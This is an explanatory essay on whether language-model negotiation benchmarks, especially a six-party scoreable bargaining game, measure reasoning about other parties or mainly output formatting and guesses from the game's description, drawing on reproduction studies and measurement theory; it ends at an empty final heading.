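# Do Language Model Benchmarks Measure Reasoning or Output Formatting? Construct Validity in Negotiation and Strategic Games

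## What a benchmark score is made of, and what construct validity means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems. Benchmarks for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, cover mathematics, science questions, computer code, and games in which several models negotiate or compete. Researchers usually name the score after an ability. For example, a model that solves many mathematics problems gets credit for mathematical reasoning. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that papers often treat the result and the ability as the same thing. Construct validity, a term from psychology, concerns whether a score supports a claim about an ability. Researchers have not settled this question for benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science,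 Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt says that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

In a negotiation game, the model writes free text, but the program that scores the game requires a definite move. The prompt therefore specifies a format for the answer, and a model that bargains well but formats badly can get the same score as one that bargains badly.

### From prompt to score

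*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), the best-studied case, adapts a classroom negotiation exercise, usually called a scoreable game. Six parties bargain over a building project with five open issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Every party has secret points for each option, adding up to at most 100, and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds of talk, the party proposing the project names a final deal. The game counts as a success if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the proposer and a second party with a veto.

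A smaller, invented game is enough to follow one score from start to finish. A ferry company wants to build a terminal and needs the consent of a fishing cooperative. The site can be the inner harbor (A1) or the old quay (A2). Ferries can run day and night (B1) or by day only (B2). The company can pay the fishermen nothing (C1), a small sum (C2) or a large one (C3). The prompt gives the model that plays the company these options, its secret points, its minimum of 55 and the messages so far. It also sets the format, here with tags borrowed from the six-party benchmark. The model writes:

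```
<SCRATCHPAD> The cooperative keeps mentioning its moorings
in the inner harbor, so it will refuse A1. The old quay,
day sailings and a small payment give me 25 + 20 + 15 = 60.
</SCRATCHPAD>
<ANSWER> We can accept the old quay if the payment stays small.
<DEAL> A2, B2, C2 </DEAL> </ANSWER>
```

The cooperative sees only the public answer. The parser, the program that extracts a move from the model's text, finds the DEAL tags and copies A2, B2, C2 as the recorded action. From here on, nothing else in the output affects the score. The scoring rule then looks up the points. The company gets 60 against its minimum of 55, and the cooperative gets, say, 90 against its minimum of 70. The game is scored as 1, and the benchmark reports the average over many games.

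The cooperative's consent is also calculated. The same is true in the six-party game, where no party votes on the final deal and the program accepts on behalf of any party whose minimum the deal meets. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) noticed this when they re-ran the game for *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*.

Now suppose the model produces the same reasoning and the same offer, but prints the word ANSWER in bold and names the deal in an ordinary sentence. A human reader would understand the offer at once, but the parser finds no deal. Depending on a rule the designers wrote beforehand, the benchmark may then record a loss, drop the game, prompt the model again or enter a default move.

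García and colleagues saw this mistake in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, and could not read a deal in 60 percent of its games. A tag error can also change how the game is played. In the benchmark's original code, a model that fails to separate its scratchpad from its public answer sends its private plans to the other players.

### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments. An employer who only wants to know whether a block-handling test predicts good workers can hire some people and check. Construct validation becomes necessary when no outside measure fully captures the quality being tested. Nobody can directly observe reasoning about other parties' interests, for example, so the case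 for a test of it has to rest on many expected links between the construct and behavior, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network.

Two of their examples apply to language models almost unchanged. In one, a test is meant to measure mathematical competence, but students often misread the questions, so a low score no longer implies weak mathematics. Likewise, a low negotiation score no longer implies weak negotiating if the model often makes formatting errors.

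Psychologists measured "empathy" by having a judge observe a stranger briefly and then predict the stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge saw people in general, so a good score was not evidence that the judge had understood that particular stranger. A model that expects every environmental group to oppose every building project has a similar advantage in a negotiation game, even if it ignores what the group says.

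*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to construct validity. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when a history test requires so much reading that poor readers fail it, or raise them, as when a question's wording gives away the answer. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct.

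If the construct is reasoning about others' interests, differences in formatting skill add construct-irrelevant variance, making the test harder for models with poor formatting. A game description that reveals what each party wants makes the test too easy. The test may also underrepresent the construct. In the six-party game, the proposer never has to persuade anyone to accept the final deal, because the program compares each party's points with its minimum. Even a perfect score would not show how the model would do against a party that needs convincing.

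Whether formatting errors make a benchmark score less valid depends on what the score is taken to mean. Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test, and he called deciding what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". A heavy reading load undermines a test of subject knowledge, but it is appropriate in a test meant to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge. Likewise, someone who wants a software agent whose offers other programs can process may count formatting as part of the ability, in which case a formatting failure is a fair reason for a low score.

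### Separating readable answers from good ones

A little algebra shows how much formatting can matter. Let $v$ be the valid-response rate, the share of outputs from which the parser recovers the action the model actually chose. Let $q$ be the success rate on those valid responses, and $d$ the average score that the benchmark gives to the invalid ones. The reported score is then

$$S = v \cdot q + (1 - v) \cdot d$$

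Suppose a benchmark counts unreadable answers as losses, so $d = 0$. Model A, with $v = 0.60$ and $q = 0.80$, scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Model B always keeps to the format ($v = 1$) and reaches a good deal 55 percent of the time ($q = 0.55$), so it scores 0.55. B ranks higher, although A does much better when the parser can read its answers.

Whether A is the better negotiator depends on the 40 percent of its outputs that the parser could not read. A model might lose track of the format when the bargaining gets hard, in which case $q$ would overstate its skill. But if a fraction $x$ of the unreadable outputs contain a good deal, A's true success rate is 0.48 + 0.40$x$, which passes B's 0.55 once $x$ exceeds 0.175. A is therefore the worse negotiator only if it does less than a quarter as well on its unreadable turns as on its readable ones.

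The same threshold applies to $d$. If the benchmark enters a default move for every unreadable answer, and that move earns more than 0.175 on average, A overtakes B without any change in what either model wrote, so the ranking depends on the designers' choice of default. A reader also can't tell from the score alone how a model earned it. With $d = 0$, a score of 0.48 could come from A's mixture or from a model that formats perfectly and succeeds 48 percent of the time, and these two models would need different improvements.

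Long games make the problem worse. Suppose a benchmark ends the game at the first unreadable turn. A model that formats 98 percent of its turns correctly, with independent errors, would complete a 24-turn game only about 62 percent of the time.

García and colleagues' results seem to include an example of this. They planned ten games per model. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, they report that 60 percent of games failed and give a 30 percent rate of deals that at least five parties accept. Four readable games can't produce a rate of 30 percent, so the figure apparently covers all ten games and counts unreadable ones as losses. That would mean three successes in four readable games, or $q = 0.75$, though four games are far too few to show that the smallest model bargains well. The larger Qwen 2.5 7B also scored 30 percent, with no failed games. Llama 3.1 8B had one failed game, and its reported 44 percent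 fits four successes in nine, so the failed game seems to have been left out of the average. The rates for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama are therefore probably not directly comparable, because unreadable games seem to count as losses only in the first.

### How benchmarks handle this in general

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on benchmark practice. The review started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, which left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read these, kept 445 and answered a long list of questions about each.

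Most of the articles, 78.2 percent, defined what they set out to measure. About half of the definitions were of contested concepts, which have many rival definitions or no clear one. The text gives this share as 47.8 percent, but the appendix lists 225 contested and 203 widely agreed definitions, which puts it slightly above half. The 78.2 percent figure deserves some caution because two reviewers who independently coded a sample of 46 papers agreed only 54 percent of the time on whether a paper defined its phenomenon, barely better than chance for a yes-or-no question. Their agreement across all the questions was moderate, at 68 percent.

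Of the benchmarks, 81.3 percent scored answers at least partly by exact matching, which gives credit only if an answer is identical to the stored one, and 40.7 percent used only exact matching. About a fifth (21.1 percent) asked for structured output such as JSON, a common data format. Just over half (53.4 percent) offered at least some evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), a press release about the review, says that reported differences between systems could therefore be due to chance. This matters a great deal for negotiation games, which are slow and expensive to run. In García and colleagues' results, GPT-4o mini scored 80 percent and Llama 3.3 70B scored 70 percent, but with ten games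 per model, that gap is a single game. The hypothetical gap between 0.48 and 0.55 would need around 390 games per model to reach conventional statistical significance.

Bean and colleagues' most relevant advice on formatting is to measure only the phenomenon being tested. They say benchmark designers should control for unrelated tasks that could affect the results, assess how the format requirement affects performance, and check that their parsers are accurate and unbiased. They also suggest testing formatting separately and letting models retry. In terms of the formula, a separate format test estimates $v$, retries bring $v$ closer to 1, and checking the parser shows whether the recorded $v$ can be trusted. Bean, Hafner and colleagues warn in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an essay for general readers, that a model that is bad at producing JSON could look incapable of many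 other tasks.

A separate format test has a limit, though, because larger models tend to be better both at formatting and at most other things. Kearns found that model size dominates benchmark results so strongly that standard statistical estimates of underlying ability often end up as proxies for size. Formatting and negotiation scores could therefore correlate across models even if formatting had no effect on the negotiation score. Reporting $v$ and $q$ separately for each model is more informative and takes almost no extra work, since the parser already counts unreadable answers.

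### Three readings of a game score

Researchers disagree about what a single score from a negotiation game measures. Abdelnabi and colleagues take success in their game as a sign of reasoning about the other parties, including theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others and predict what they will do. García and colleagues suspect that the game mostly measures how well a model guesses a compromise from the setup and follows the format. A third position comes from work on mathematics and science questions. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) treats some unreadable answers as failures that matter to anyone deploying the model. Applied to games, this approach would make following the format part of the skill.

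## The view that negotiation scores show reasoning about other parties

In the six-party game, the lead party must propose a deal that at least four others will accept, without seeing how many points it gives them. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that a model can do this reliably only if it adds up its own points correctly, infers what the others want and searches for a deal that suits enough of them. Few deals pass, so luck explains little of a model's success. This argument holds if models can't find the same deals in an easier way.

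### How the game runs

In one version of the game, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It needs a grant from the Ministry of Culture and Sport, and both the company and the ministry have a veto. The other parties are an environmental group called the Green Alliance, the local workers' union, the neighboring cities and the governor. All six bargain over the grant (four options), the location of the buildings (three), the environmental impact (three), compensation for the neighboring cities (five) and hiring rules (four), which makes 720 possible deals.

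Each party's model first gets a prompt with this public description, its own score sheet and its minimum score. The company, for example, gets 35 points for a grant of £2 billion, 29 for £1.5 billion, 20 for £1 billion and none for no grant. It may not accept a deal worth less than 55 points in total. The ministry needs at least 65 points and prefers the £1 billion grant. A party may not reveal its numbers, but it may say which options matter to it.

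The company opens by proposing its ideal deal. The parties then take 24 turns in shuffled order, four each. On its turn, a model receives its first prompt again, the last six public messages and any plan it wrote for itself on its previous turn. It writes its scratchpad and a public message of two or three sentences, using the tags shown earlier. If it has another turn, it adds a secret plan between PLAN tags. After the last turn, the company proposes the final deal.

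By the original count, 55 of the 720 deals pass (7.6 percent), and 12 of those satisfy all six parties. García and colleagues counted 77 after correcting what they describe as a bug in the analysis code. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, also re-ran the benchmark and counted 55. On either count, a random deal passes less than 11 percent of the time.

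One of GPT-4's scratchpads shows the kind of reasoning the game is supposed to reward. Playing the company, the model considers a deal with offshore buildings and correctly counts 58 points for itself. It then notes that the ministry wants a mix of onshore and offshore buildings and switches to one. That lowers its own total to 52, below its minimum, so it cuts the compensation for the neighboring cities and gets back to 57. Abdelnabi and colleagues present this as adapting to another party after a correct inference, and the mixed location is indeed the ministry's favorite. But the first deal already gave the ministry 68 points on its score sheet, three more than it needed. The correct inference therefore made no difference to whether the ministry would agree, and a pass-or-fail score can't reflect reasoning of this kind.

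### What the metrics are meant to show

Abdelnabi and colleagues report several numbers besides the success rate, and they tie each one to a different skill.

| Metric | Definition | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Final success | Share of games whose final deal meets the minimum of at least five parties, including both veto holders; a stricter version requires all six | Ability to reach agreement |
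| Any success | Share of games in which the lead party proposed a passing deal at any turn | Whether agreement was ever within reach |
| Own score | Points that a party's proposals give to itself | Whether the party plays its assigned role |
| Collective score | Average points that a party's proposals give to all six | Correct inferences about the others' goals |
| Wrong deals | Share of proposals worth less than the proposer's own minimum | Arithmetic |
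| Score leakage | Share of public messages that reveal secret scores, with GPT-4 as judge | Keeping information confidential, which they relate to theory of mind |

The collective score comes closest to measuring reasoning about other parties, because the proposer cannot see the other five score sheets. In GPT-4's best games, the company's own score falls from turn to turn while the collective score rises, as might happen if the model were learning to accommodate the others. But almost any concession would raise the average, because the company starts from its ideal deal, which is worth 19 points to the ministry and nothing to the neighboring cities or the Green Alliance.

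Score leakage partly measures formatting. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that most leaks in their runs came from the tag error described earlier, which exposes a model's scratchpad.

### What formatting alone could score

GPT-4 reached a passing final deal in 81 percent of its games, and GPT-3.5 did so in 20 percent. With about 20 games each, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 60 to 90 percent for GPT-4 and 10 to 40 percent for GPT-3.5, so the difference is probably not due to chance. GPT-4 scored 68 percent in a run with more random sampling. Abdelnabi and colleagues left out two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, because they did not follow the basic format.

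A model that formats perfectly but cannot tell a good deal from a bad one would have a valid-response rate of 100 percent and a success rate of about 8 percent. In the original study, the researchers tested almost exactly this case by telling GPT-4 to propose a random deal on every turn in 120 games, and 10 percent of the final deals passed. The same model reached 81 percent in the main experiment, so its skill with tags cannot explain the difference.

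Correct arithmetic alone would not raise a model's success rate much. The company's score sheet gives it at least 55 points in 354 of the 720 deals, and 55 of those 354 deals would succeed. A company that always added correctly but picked among the 354 at random would therefore succeed about 16 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 hardly did better than that. The strongest point in favor of the view is that GPT-4 did so much better that it must have used some information about what the others would accept, either from the game's description or from their messages.

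The 61-point gap between the two models is harder to interpret because some of it probably reflects how well they add up numbers. GPT-3.5 made proposals below its own minimum 19 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for GPT-4. A lead party that accepts less than its own minimum fails even if it has understood everyone else perfectly.

A simple program can also find passing deals without modeling the other parties. Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote one that starts from a random deal and lets the parties change it in turn, with the company going last. Each party switches one option at a time to its favorite, beginning with the issue it cares about most, and stops when it reaches its minimum. Of the distinct deals the program produced, 37 percent passed. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce this figure because the original description does not define priority precisely enough.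 Their version goes through the issues in random order, and 63 percent of its deals passed. Its rate of agreement among all six parties was 47 percent, compared with 33 percent for GPT-4.

This program has an advantage over any single player because it uses every party's true score sheet. But the models in the game also have all those sheets between them, and each pushes for a deal that scores well on its own. A lead party could therefore do fairly well by adjusting the latest proposal until it meets its own minimum. These percentages count distinct deals rather than games, so the comparison with GPT-4 is only rough. Still, a score in the 60s is weak evidence of theory of mind in this game.

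### Guessing preferences before anyone speaks

Abdelnabi and colleagues also directly tested whether models could infer other parties' preferences. Before the negotiation began, each model saw only its own first prompt and had to guess which option every party preferred on every issue. GPT-4 was right 61 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 42 percent. Random guessing would be right about 27 percent of the time.

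A model can't work out what a workers' union wants through formatting skill, so this result clearly reflects something else. The prompts do contain a few of the answers. The company's prompt, for instance, includes the Green Alliance's top priority (enhancing the environment) and the neighboring cities' preference for higher compensation, which settles two of the 25 guesses (five parties on five issues). But GPT-4 also got things right that weren't in any prompt. It often recognized that a party had no stake in an issue, such as the Green Alliance on hiring rules. It also distinguished parties that would want the project to succeed from those that would want to limit it.

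The test measures the ability to infer what a party wants from its name and role, which Abdelnabi and colleagues describe as commonsense reasoning from the game's semantics. García and colleagues' single-agent baseline also relies on how much the description alone reveals about the parties. People make such inferences too, and it seems fair to call this part of theory of mind. Like the old empathy tests, though, the test rewards a good picture of people in general, while a negotiator also has to notice when a particular union doesn't behave like most unions. Asking the same questions again after the 24th turn would show how much a model had learned from the conversation.

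### Harder games

Raising the parties' minimums reduces the number of passing deals without changing the issues, the tags or the number of turns. With 30 passing deals instead of 55, GPT-4's success fell from 81 to 65 percent, and with 17 it fell to 30 percent. Since the formatting task had not changed, formatting errors are very unlikely to explain the 51-point drop.

A random player's success rate would also fall, from 7.6 to 4.2 to 2.4 percent, so the drop is not specific to reasoning about others. GPT-4 succeeded about 11, 16 and 13 times as often as chance. It seems to aim for roughly the right region of deals and miss more often when fewer deals count as successes.

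In a more informative variation, Abdelnabi and colleagues added a seventh party and a sixth issue, which made 2,880 possible deals, and set the scores so that 204 of them pass. The share of passing deals was 7.1 percent, almost the same as before, but GPT-4's success rate fell to 63 percent over 80 games. As the view predicts, the game with one more party to satisfy was harder, even though a random deal was about as likely to pass. But the game was also longer, which gave the models more turns on which to make mistakes of any kind.

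GPT-4 does not seem to have relied on remembering the classroom exercise. It scored 86 percent when the researchers changed the names of the parties and issues, and 65, 70 and 86 percent on three new games.

### Greedy players and saboteurs

The researchers then changed some parties' goals. They told greedy parties to maximize their own points while still seeking a deal, and they told a saboteur to prevent one. The prompts did not specify which deals to propose, but GPT-4 proposed deals that fit each role. When playing a greedy environmental group, it proposed deals that were better for itself but still fairly good for the others, and when playing a saboteur, it proposed deals that were bad for the group as a whole. GPT-3.5 did not propose such deals as a saboteur. Success fell from 81 percent to 57 percent with a greedy environmental group, 27 percent with a greedy lead party and 63 percent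 with a saboteur.

Formatting skill can't explain why the content of the proposals changed with the role. However, a greedy party only needs to read its own score sheet. Better evidence comes from a version in which the saboteur had to work against one named party without seeing that party's points. The targeted party still scored lower on average. Harming someone's interests on purpose requires some belief about what those interests are, even if the belief comes from the public description.

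Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated these experiments with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B, an open model. Greedy parties again kept more for themselves, and the saboteur's target again lost out, but the effect on agreement was different. A greedy environmental group raised the success rate from 55 to 80 percent for GPT-4o mini and from 85 to 95 percent for Qwen. A saboteur raised GPT-4o mini's rate from 55 to 90 percent. They suggest that one greedy party may induce the others to make concessions earlier. This is possible, and with 20 games per condition the increases could be due to chance, but it is strange for a measure of cooperation to rise when one party is trying to sabotage the talks.

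### Does the talk matter?

A less prominent result in the original study may be the most relevant to whether models use what others tell them. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 20 percent of games when it played all six parties, and in 50 percent when it played only the lead party and GPT-4 played the other five. The lead party makes the final proposal alone, and its model, formatting skill and description of the game were the same in both cases. Only the messages it received were different. The success rate of an all-GPT-4 group fell from 81 to 62 percent when GPT-3.5 replaced the parties that stood to benefit from the project.

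So the messages probably affect the final deal, at least for a weak lead party. With around 20 games per condition, the difference between 20 and 50 percent is only suggestive. GPT-3.5 could also have copied better proposals from its partners without reasoning about their preferences. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that parties may copy bad proposals too, repeating a deal that falls below the proposer's own minimum. Their ablation of the instruction to consider others' preferences tests the reasoning more directly.

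### Later scores

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. Abdelnabi and colleagues did the original runs in the table, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did the re-runs. All the runs used the base game.

| Player | Run | At least five parties (%) | All six parties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 81 | 33 |
| Llama 2 70B | Original | 76 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 20 | 8 |
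| GPT-4o | Re-run | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Re-run | 85 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | Re-run | 95 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | Re-run | 90 | 65 |
| Rule-based program | Re-run | 63 | 47 |

The two distilled models are smaller open models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. They come close to solving the base game. Their results for all six parties are more impressive, since only 12 of the 720 deals qualify. They are the only language models here that beat the rule-based program on that measure. This fits the view that reasoning matters, but it doesn't show whether the extra reasoning went into understanding the other parties or searching through combinations.

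Qwen2.5 72B shows why the stricter measure is useful. It reached a passing deal in 17 of 20 games (85 percent), but none of those deals satisfied all six parties. Of the 55 possible passing deals, 12 satisfy all six, so 17 passing deals picked at random would usually include three or four that do. Qwen seems to have repeatedly settled on compromises that left one party out, even though the lead party's prompt offers a bonus for unanimity. A model can get a high score by habitually compromising, without paying much attention to the particular parties in the game.

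A recent successor to the game, from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), replaces the automatic acceptance with real votes. Five parties negotiate over five issues and vote after every proposal, and a deal needs four of the five votes. In the baseline condition, GPT-5.4-Mini reached agreement in 99.5 percent of games without its reasoning mode and in 95.5 percent with it. In some agreements, at least one party had voted for a deal below its own minimum. These made up 67.8 percent without reasoning and 14.7 percent with it, apparently as a share of all agreements. If so, the model reached agreements free of such votes in about 32 percent of games without reasoning and about 81 percent with it.

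The raw agreement rate therefore ranks the two modes in the wrong order. It is also evidence against a pure formatting explanation, because with 99.5 percent agreement, hardly any votes could have been unreadable. The model voted badly, but in the correct format. In the original game, automatic acceptance prevents this kind of mistake at the end. Not all newer models have high agreement rates. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed in 94.5 percent of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 47 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5 percent.

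### The same inference in other benchmarks

Many researchers infer skill from outcomes in the same way. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the six-party benchmark as finding that GPT-4-class models have negotiation reasoning that carries over between games. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) summarizes two more examples. Davidson and colleagues (2024) treat negotiations over several issues as a test of agency and fault the models for often accepting an offer when a clearly better one exists. Results on NegotiationArena, a 2024 platform with several kinds of bargaining, led its makers to conclude that models have a limited range of strategies. GTBench applies the idea to game-theory tasks, and its creators interpret the results as strategic reasoning.

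Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the inference most explicitly in *PieArena*. Their benchmark uses two-party exercises from business school courses. One measure, joint gain, is how much better off the two sides are together than if they had walked away, as a share of the maximum possible. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 0.960 on a job-offer exercise, against 0.874 for 23 pairs of business students and 0.754 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This measure is more demanding than a pass mark. A pair can get close to 1 only if each side gives way on the issues that matter more to the other, so the two must somehow find out which issues those are.

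For their ranking, Zhu and colleagues pit different models against each other and estimate a number $\theta$ for each. The expected share of the joint gain that goes to model $i$ against model $j$ is

$$\mu = \text{logistic}\big((\theta_i - \theta_j) + \gamma x + \phi_s\big)$$

where $\gamma x$ corrects for who spoke first and $\phi_s$ for any advantage of one role over the other in scenario $s$. They call $\theta$ "latent negotiation skill". Statistically, it is whatever else makes a model win consistently. That could include understanding the opponent, stubbornness or arithmetic, and also reliable formatting, because both sides must report the final deal as JSON. Formatting probably plays a smaller part here than in most benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 candidate models and required each to complete a trial negotiation with a verified agreement, among other conditions, and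 only 13 models made it into the final ranking.

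## The view that the scores show formatting and guesses from the game's description

García and colleagues re-ran the six-party game with ten models and confirmed several of its designers' findings, including that most small models can't keep to the required format. But they dispute that the game measures cooperation, communication or negotiation. They hypothesize that a high score mainly reflects skill at guessing a workable compromise from the game's description and following the format. Their main evidence is that a model playing alone did about as well as a full group.

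### A proposer with nobody to talk to

In the single-agent baseline, one model plays the company and the other five parties never speak. The model gets the company's usual first prompt. In the short version, it sees the company's opening proposal, thinks it over once and names the final deal. In the longer version, it has six turns and can revise its earlier proposal and plan on each one. The program scores the final deal as usual, and acceptance is automatic, so the other parties don't need to take part.

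GPT-4o mini reached a passing deal in 80 percent of games with all six parties. Playing alone, it reached one in 80 percent of games with six turns and 90 percent of games with one turn. Each figure comes from ten games, and none of the deals satisfied all six parties. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, reached a passing deal in 60 percent of its games with partners. Playing alone, it gave the same answer every time, and that answer passed in both the six-turn and one-turn versions.

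With six players, 11.2 percent of GPT-4o mini's proposals fell below the proposer's own minimum, compared with none when it played alone. These figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers all six roles and the second only the company's. Still, bad proposals from partners can mislead the party that makes the final one. Equal success rates could therefore result from messages that gave the company useful information but also led it into errors.

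The rule-based program in the original study also uses no conversation, but each party in it improves the deal using its own true score sheet. The lone model gets no information from the other five sheets, so its success must come from the game's description, its own points or general habits of compromise.

### What the description gives away

García and colleagues attribute the result to how much the description reveals about the other parties. Their example uses the version of the game in which the company is called SportCo and the environmental group is the Environmental League. The score sheets are the same as in the Eventix version. In the text on one issue, the League argues that the project might damage local dolphin and sea lion populations. SportCo can infer that the League will want the option that improves the environment and reject the one that permits lasting damage. In the text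 on another issue, other cities expect to lose tourists and want compensation. SportCo can therefore rule out paying nothing and go straight to a middle figure, such as $300 million instead of $600 million.

The score sheets largely support this. The League gets 55 of its 100 points for improving the environment and none for permanent damage. The other cities get 30 points for $300 million, one short of their minimum, and any limit on building over water makes up the difference. But the description doesn't reveal how many points each party needs. An obvious compromise would meet the League halfway on both of its issues, with some building on water and measures to maintain the ecological balance. That gives the League 47 points, three short of the 50 it needs.

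A deal that leaves the League three points below its minimum can still pass, because one party can be unhappy as long as it has no veto. SportCo can therefore use a very crude strategy of taking a middle option on every issue. Three issues have one middle option each, and the public funding and the hiring rules have two each, so there are four such deals. Three of them pass, with only the League below its minimum. The fourth gives SportCo 50 points, five below its own minimum. A player that took the middle of everything and added up its own points correctly would succeed every time, without knowing who the other parties were.

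GPT-4o mini's results look like what this strategy would produce. It passed in 25 of its 30 games, with and without partners, but none of those 25 deals satisfied everyone, although more than a fifth of all passing deals do. This doesn't prove that the model always splits the difference, since other deals also leave one party unsatisfied. In the original study, GPT-4 satisfied all six parties in a third of its games. None of the middle deals can do that, so it must have done something else in at least those games.

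Avoiding the extremes matters most on funding. Only four of the 180 deals that give the company the full amount it wants pass, and none of the 180 deals without any funding do. In both cases, the ministry can hardly ever get the 65 points it needs. A model needs little insight to guess that whoever pays would like to pay less and that the company still needs some money.

### Finding any passing deal

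García and colleagues also argue that the parties have little left to bargain over once they have found a passing deal. A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would give one party more points without giving another party fewer. By their count, 62 of the 77 passing deals are efficient. They conclude that the models' shared task is to find any acceptable deal, and that looking for a better one is mostly pointless.

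Their total is 77 rather than the original 55 because they count a bonus for unanimity. In 22 deals, the other five parties all reach their minimums, but the company scores only 46 to 54 points on its own sheet. Under its prompt, the company gets ten extra points if everyone agrees, which is enough to reach its minimum of 55. Counting these deals seems reasonable, and it raises the number that satisfy everyone from 12 to 34.

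The argument is right about the success rate, which treats all passing deals alike. It is less convincing about the game itself. García and colleagues call the game almost zero-sum once the models reach the passing deals, but in a zero-sum game the total points are fixed. By their figures, the average party gets 51.5 points in the worst passing deal and 69.8 in the best, so one group could do much better than another with the same success rate. The argument also fits some versions of the game better than others. In one of the three additional games, only 34 of the 89 passing deals are efficient.

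There is also more room for mutual gain among the failing deals than they report. They write that 705 of the 720 deals would be efficient if a failed negotiation didn't give each party its minimum, but the published score sheets contradict this. In the Eventix version, any deal with no grant and £100 million in compensation can be improved by raising the grant to £1 billion and the compensation to £200 million. The company gains 15 points, the ministry 43, the neighboring cities 10, the governor 20 and the union 8, and the Green Alliance loses nothing. Similar trades improve at least 144 of the 720 deals. The figure of 705 is probably a slip, since it equals 720 minus the 15 passing deals that are not efficient. Bargaining could therefore help a group that starts far from agreement, even if it adds little near the end.

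The automatic acceptance supports their case more directly, because only the company has a decision to make. The other parties can affect the outcome only by changing what the company proposes. García and colleagues recommend real votes for future benchmarks and add that a player without partners should do badly in any game that tests communication. The later game by Sarker and colleagues has real votes.

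### How the small models failed

The evidence for the formatting half of their hypothesis comes mostly from the small models. This table shows all ten models in the full six-party game, with ten games planned for each.

| Model | Failed games (%) | Proposals below own minimum (%) | Passing final deals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 11.2 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 7.3 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 9.2 | 60 |
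| Llama 3.0 70B | 0 | 7.0 | 40 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0 | 8.8 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 14.2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 18.0 | 44 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60 | 19.5 | 30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | not reported | not reported |

Qwen 2.5 1.5B failed as the formatting explanation predicts. It wrote about the right topics but made the tag errors described earlier and also invented tags, such as one for suggestions. A parser with looser rules might have recovered some of these answers, though not those without a complete deal.

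The two Llama models with failed games had a different problem, which was that they drifted into long monologues or produced random words and characters. Llama 2 13B kept writing irrelevant text until the researchers stopped it by hand, and it used about 13 times as much energy per game as the larger Qwen 2.5 32B. No parser could find a deal in such output, so attributing these failures to formatting alone would be misleading. The failures may depend on the setup, since Abdelnabi and colleagues reported a 57 percent success rate for the same Llama 2 model.

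DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B is the most useful case for separating readable answers from good ones. All ten of its games produced a readable outcome, even though it left out tags on many turns and so exposed its private text to the other players. None of the games succeeded. Almost half of its proposals were worth less to the proposer than its own minimum, so it often failed before the other parties' interests mattered.

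Formatting determines whether some small models get a score at all, but it explains much less of the difference among models that finish their games. Seven of the ten models had no failed games, and their success rates ranged from 0 to 80 percent. Phi-4 made tag errors on 0.4 percent of its turns but succeeded in only three games.

### Three claims about the score

Critics of the benchmark could be claiming that a high score requires no communication, that it requires no reasoning about the other parties, or that it requires only correct formatting. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

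The claim about formatting is wrong, and García and colleagues don't make it in this strong form. A player that formats perfectly but picks deals at random would score about 11 percent even by their more generous count of 77 passing deals in 720, while GPT-4o mini scored 80 percent. The random player would pass at least eight games out of ten less than once in a million attempts. GPT-4o mini needs correct formatting to earn the other 69 points, but it earns them through the deals it proposes.

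The other games lead to the same conclusion. All the games use the same tags, but García and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's success with partners fell from 80 percent in the base game to 40, 0 and 10 percent in the three additional games. Between 8 and 12 percent of deals pass in those games, so in two of them the model did no better than chance, and whatever it did to find a compromise in the base game did not work there.

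### Does talking make a difference?

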